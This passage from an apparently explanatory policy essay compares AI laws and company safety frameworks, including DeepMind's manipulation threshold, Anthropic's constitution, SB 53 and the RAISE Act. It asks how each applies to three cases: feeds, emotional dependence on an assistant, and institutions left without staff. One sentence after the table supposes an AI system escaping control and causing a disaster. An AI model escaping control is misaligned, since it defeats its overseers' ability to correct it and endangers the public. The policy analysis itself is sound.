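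Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. Reaching the threshold triggers a safety review before an external launch. The two companies disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the risks that can delay a model. Experiments partly support both views, since chatbots can persuade people in open debate but a hidden campaign had little effect over eight weeks. Neither company's threshold would cover the man in case 2, because his assistant is not trying to persuade him of anything.

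Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 comes closest to his situation. Under it, Claude should support people's independent thinking, avoid flattery and not encourage reliance that a person would reject on reflection. According to the constitution, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should help while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support.

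Anthropic uses this constitution to train Claude, so it can change millions of conversations. But these passages describe aims for Claude's behaviour and don't set a level of dependence at which Anthropic must hold back a release. The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize illegitimate power over society, but none concerns dependence. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their figures can't show whether it works.

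### The three cases under these rules

| Rule or document | Can it stop a release or force a change? | Case 1: the video feed | Case 2: the assistant | Case 3: institutions without staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mostly disclosure, plus whatever the developer's own framework commits it to | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU ban on manipulation | Yes | Doubtful | No manipulative technique | Not covered |
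| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes, for companies that sign | Not covered; a ranking model is not general-purpose | Doubtful | Possibly, as concentration of power |
| SB 243 | Yes, it can force changes to a chatbot | Not covered | Little help for an adult who knows it is AI | Not covered |
| Rulings and settlement on addictive design | Yes, subject to appeals and court approval | Covered for minors only | Not covered | Not covered |
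| OpenAI's 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's constitution | No, it guides Claude's behaviour | Not covered | Covered as an aim | In part; it opposes illegitimate power, but ordinary automation is legitimate |

Case 3 appears in the table as a gradual replacement of staff. If one of the AI systems escaped control and caused a disaster during the replacement, the laws on frontier models would apply to that incident.

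### Is separate law a better home?

The argument for separate law is strongest for feeds. A consumer or child-safety law can cover a ranking model too small to meet a computing threshold, and can target the company that chooses the weights. It also doesn't require a minimum of 50 victims. In Los Angeles, one young woman could bring a claim, whereas IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that individuals cannot sue under the RAISE Act. Keeping the subjects separate also means that an office preparing for biological attacks doesn't have to rule on bedtime limits.

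But existing law has gaps too. Courts usually act after people have been hurt, and American litigation has concentrated on children. News From The States reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the ruling against Meta but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do. The judge's reason for leaving the algorithms unchanged also shows how hard it is to change an industry by suing one company at a time, whereas a legislature could apply the same rule to every feed.

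Competition law is a doubtful remedy here. It could help if viewers are stuck with one dominant app and would switch to a less harmful one. But more rivals might increase the pressure to rank videos by watch time. If the companies privately agreed to close their feeds at midnight, they might be accused of acting as a cartel. A law or a court-approved settlement avoids this problem.

The argument for using frontier AI law is stronger when developers hold the evidence. Only OpenAI can count how many ChatGPT users seem emotionally attached to it, and only Anthropic can search large numbers of Claude's conversations for signs of harm. A legislature could require large developers to publish such figures regularly without calling dependence a catastrophe or making it grounds for blocking a model. Consumer regulators could then decide whether to act on the figures. The requirement would also produce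 evidence about adults like the man in case 2, whom current laws mostly overlook.

Neither kind of law helps much with case 3. A consumer law depends on a customer having a complaint, but the delivery firm's customers are getting cheaper deliveries, and SB 53 depends on an incident. The yearly test of whether a tax office can work without AI would fit better in public administration law, where a legislature could require it without proving that anyone had been harmed.
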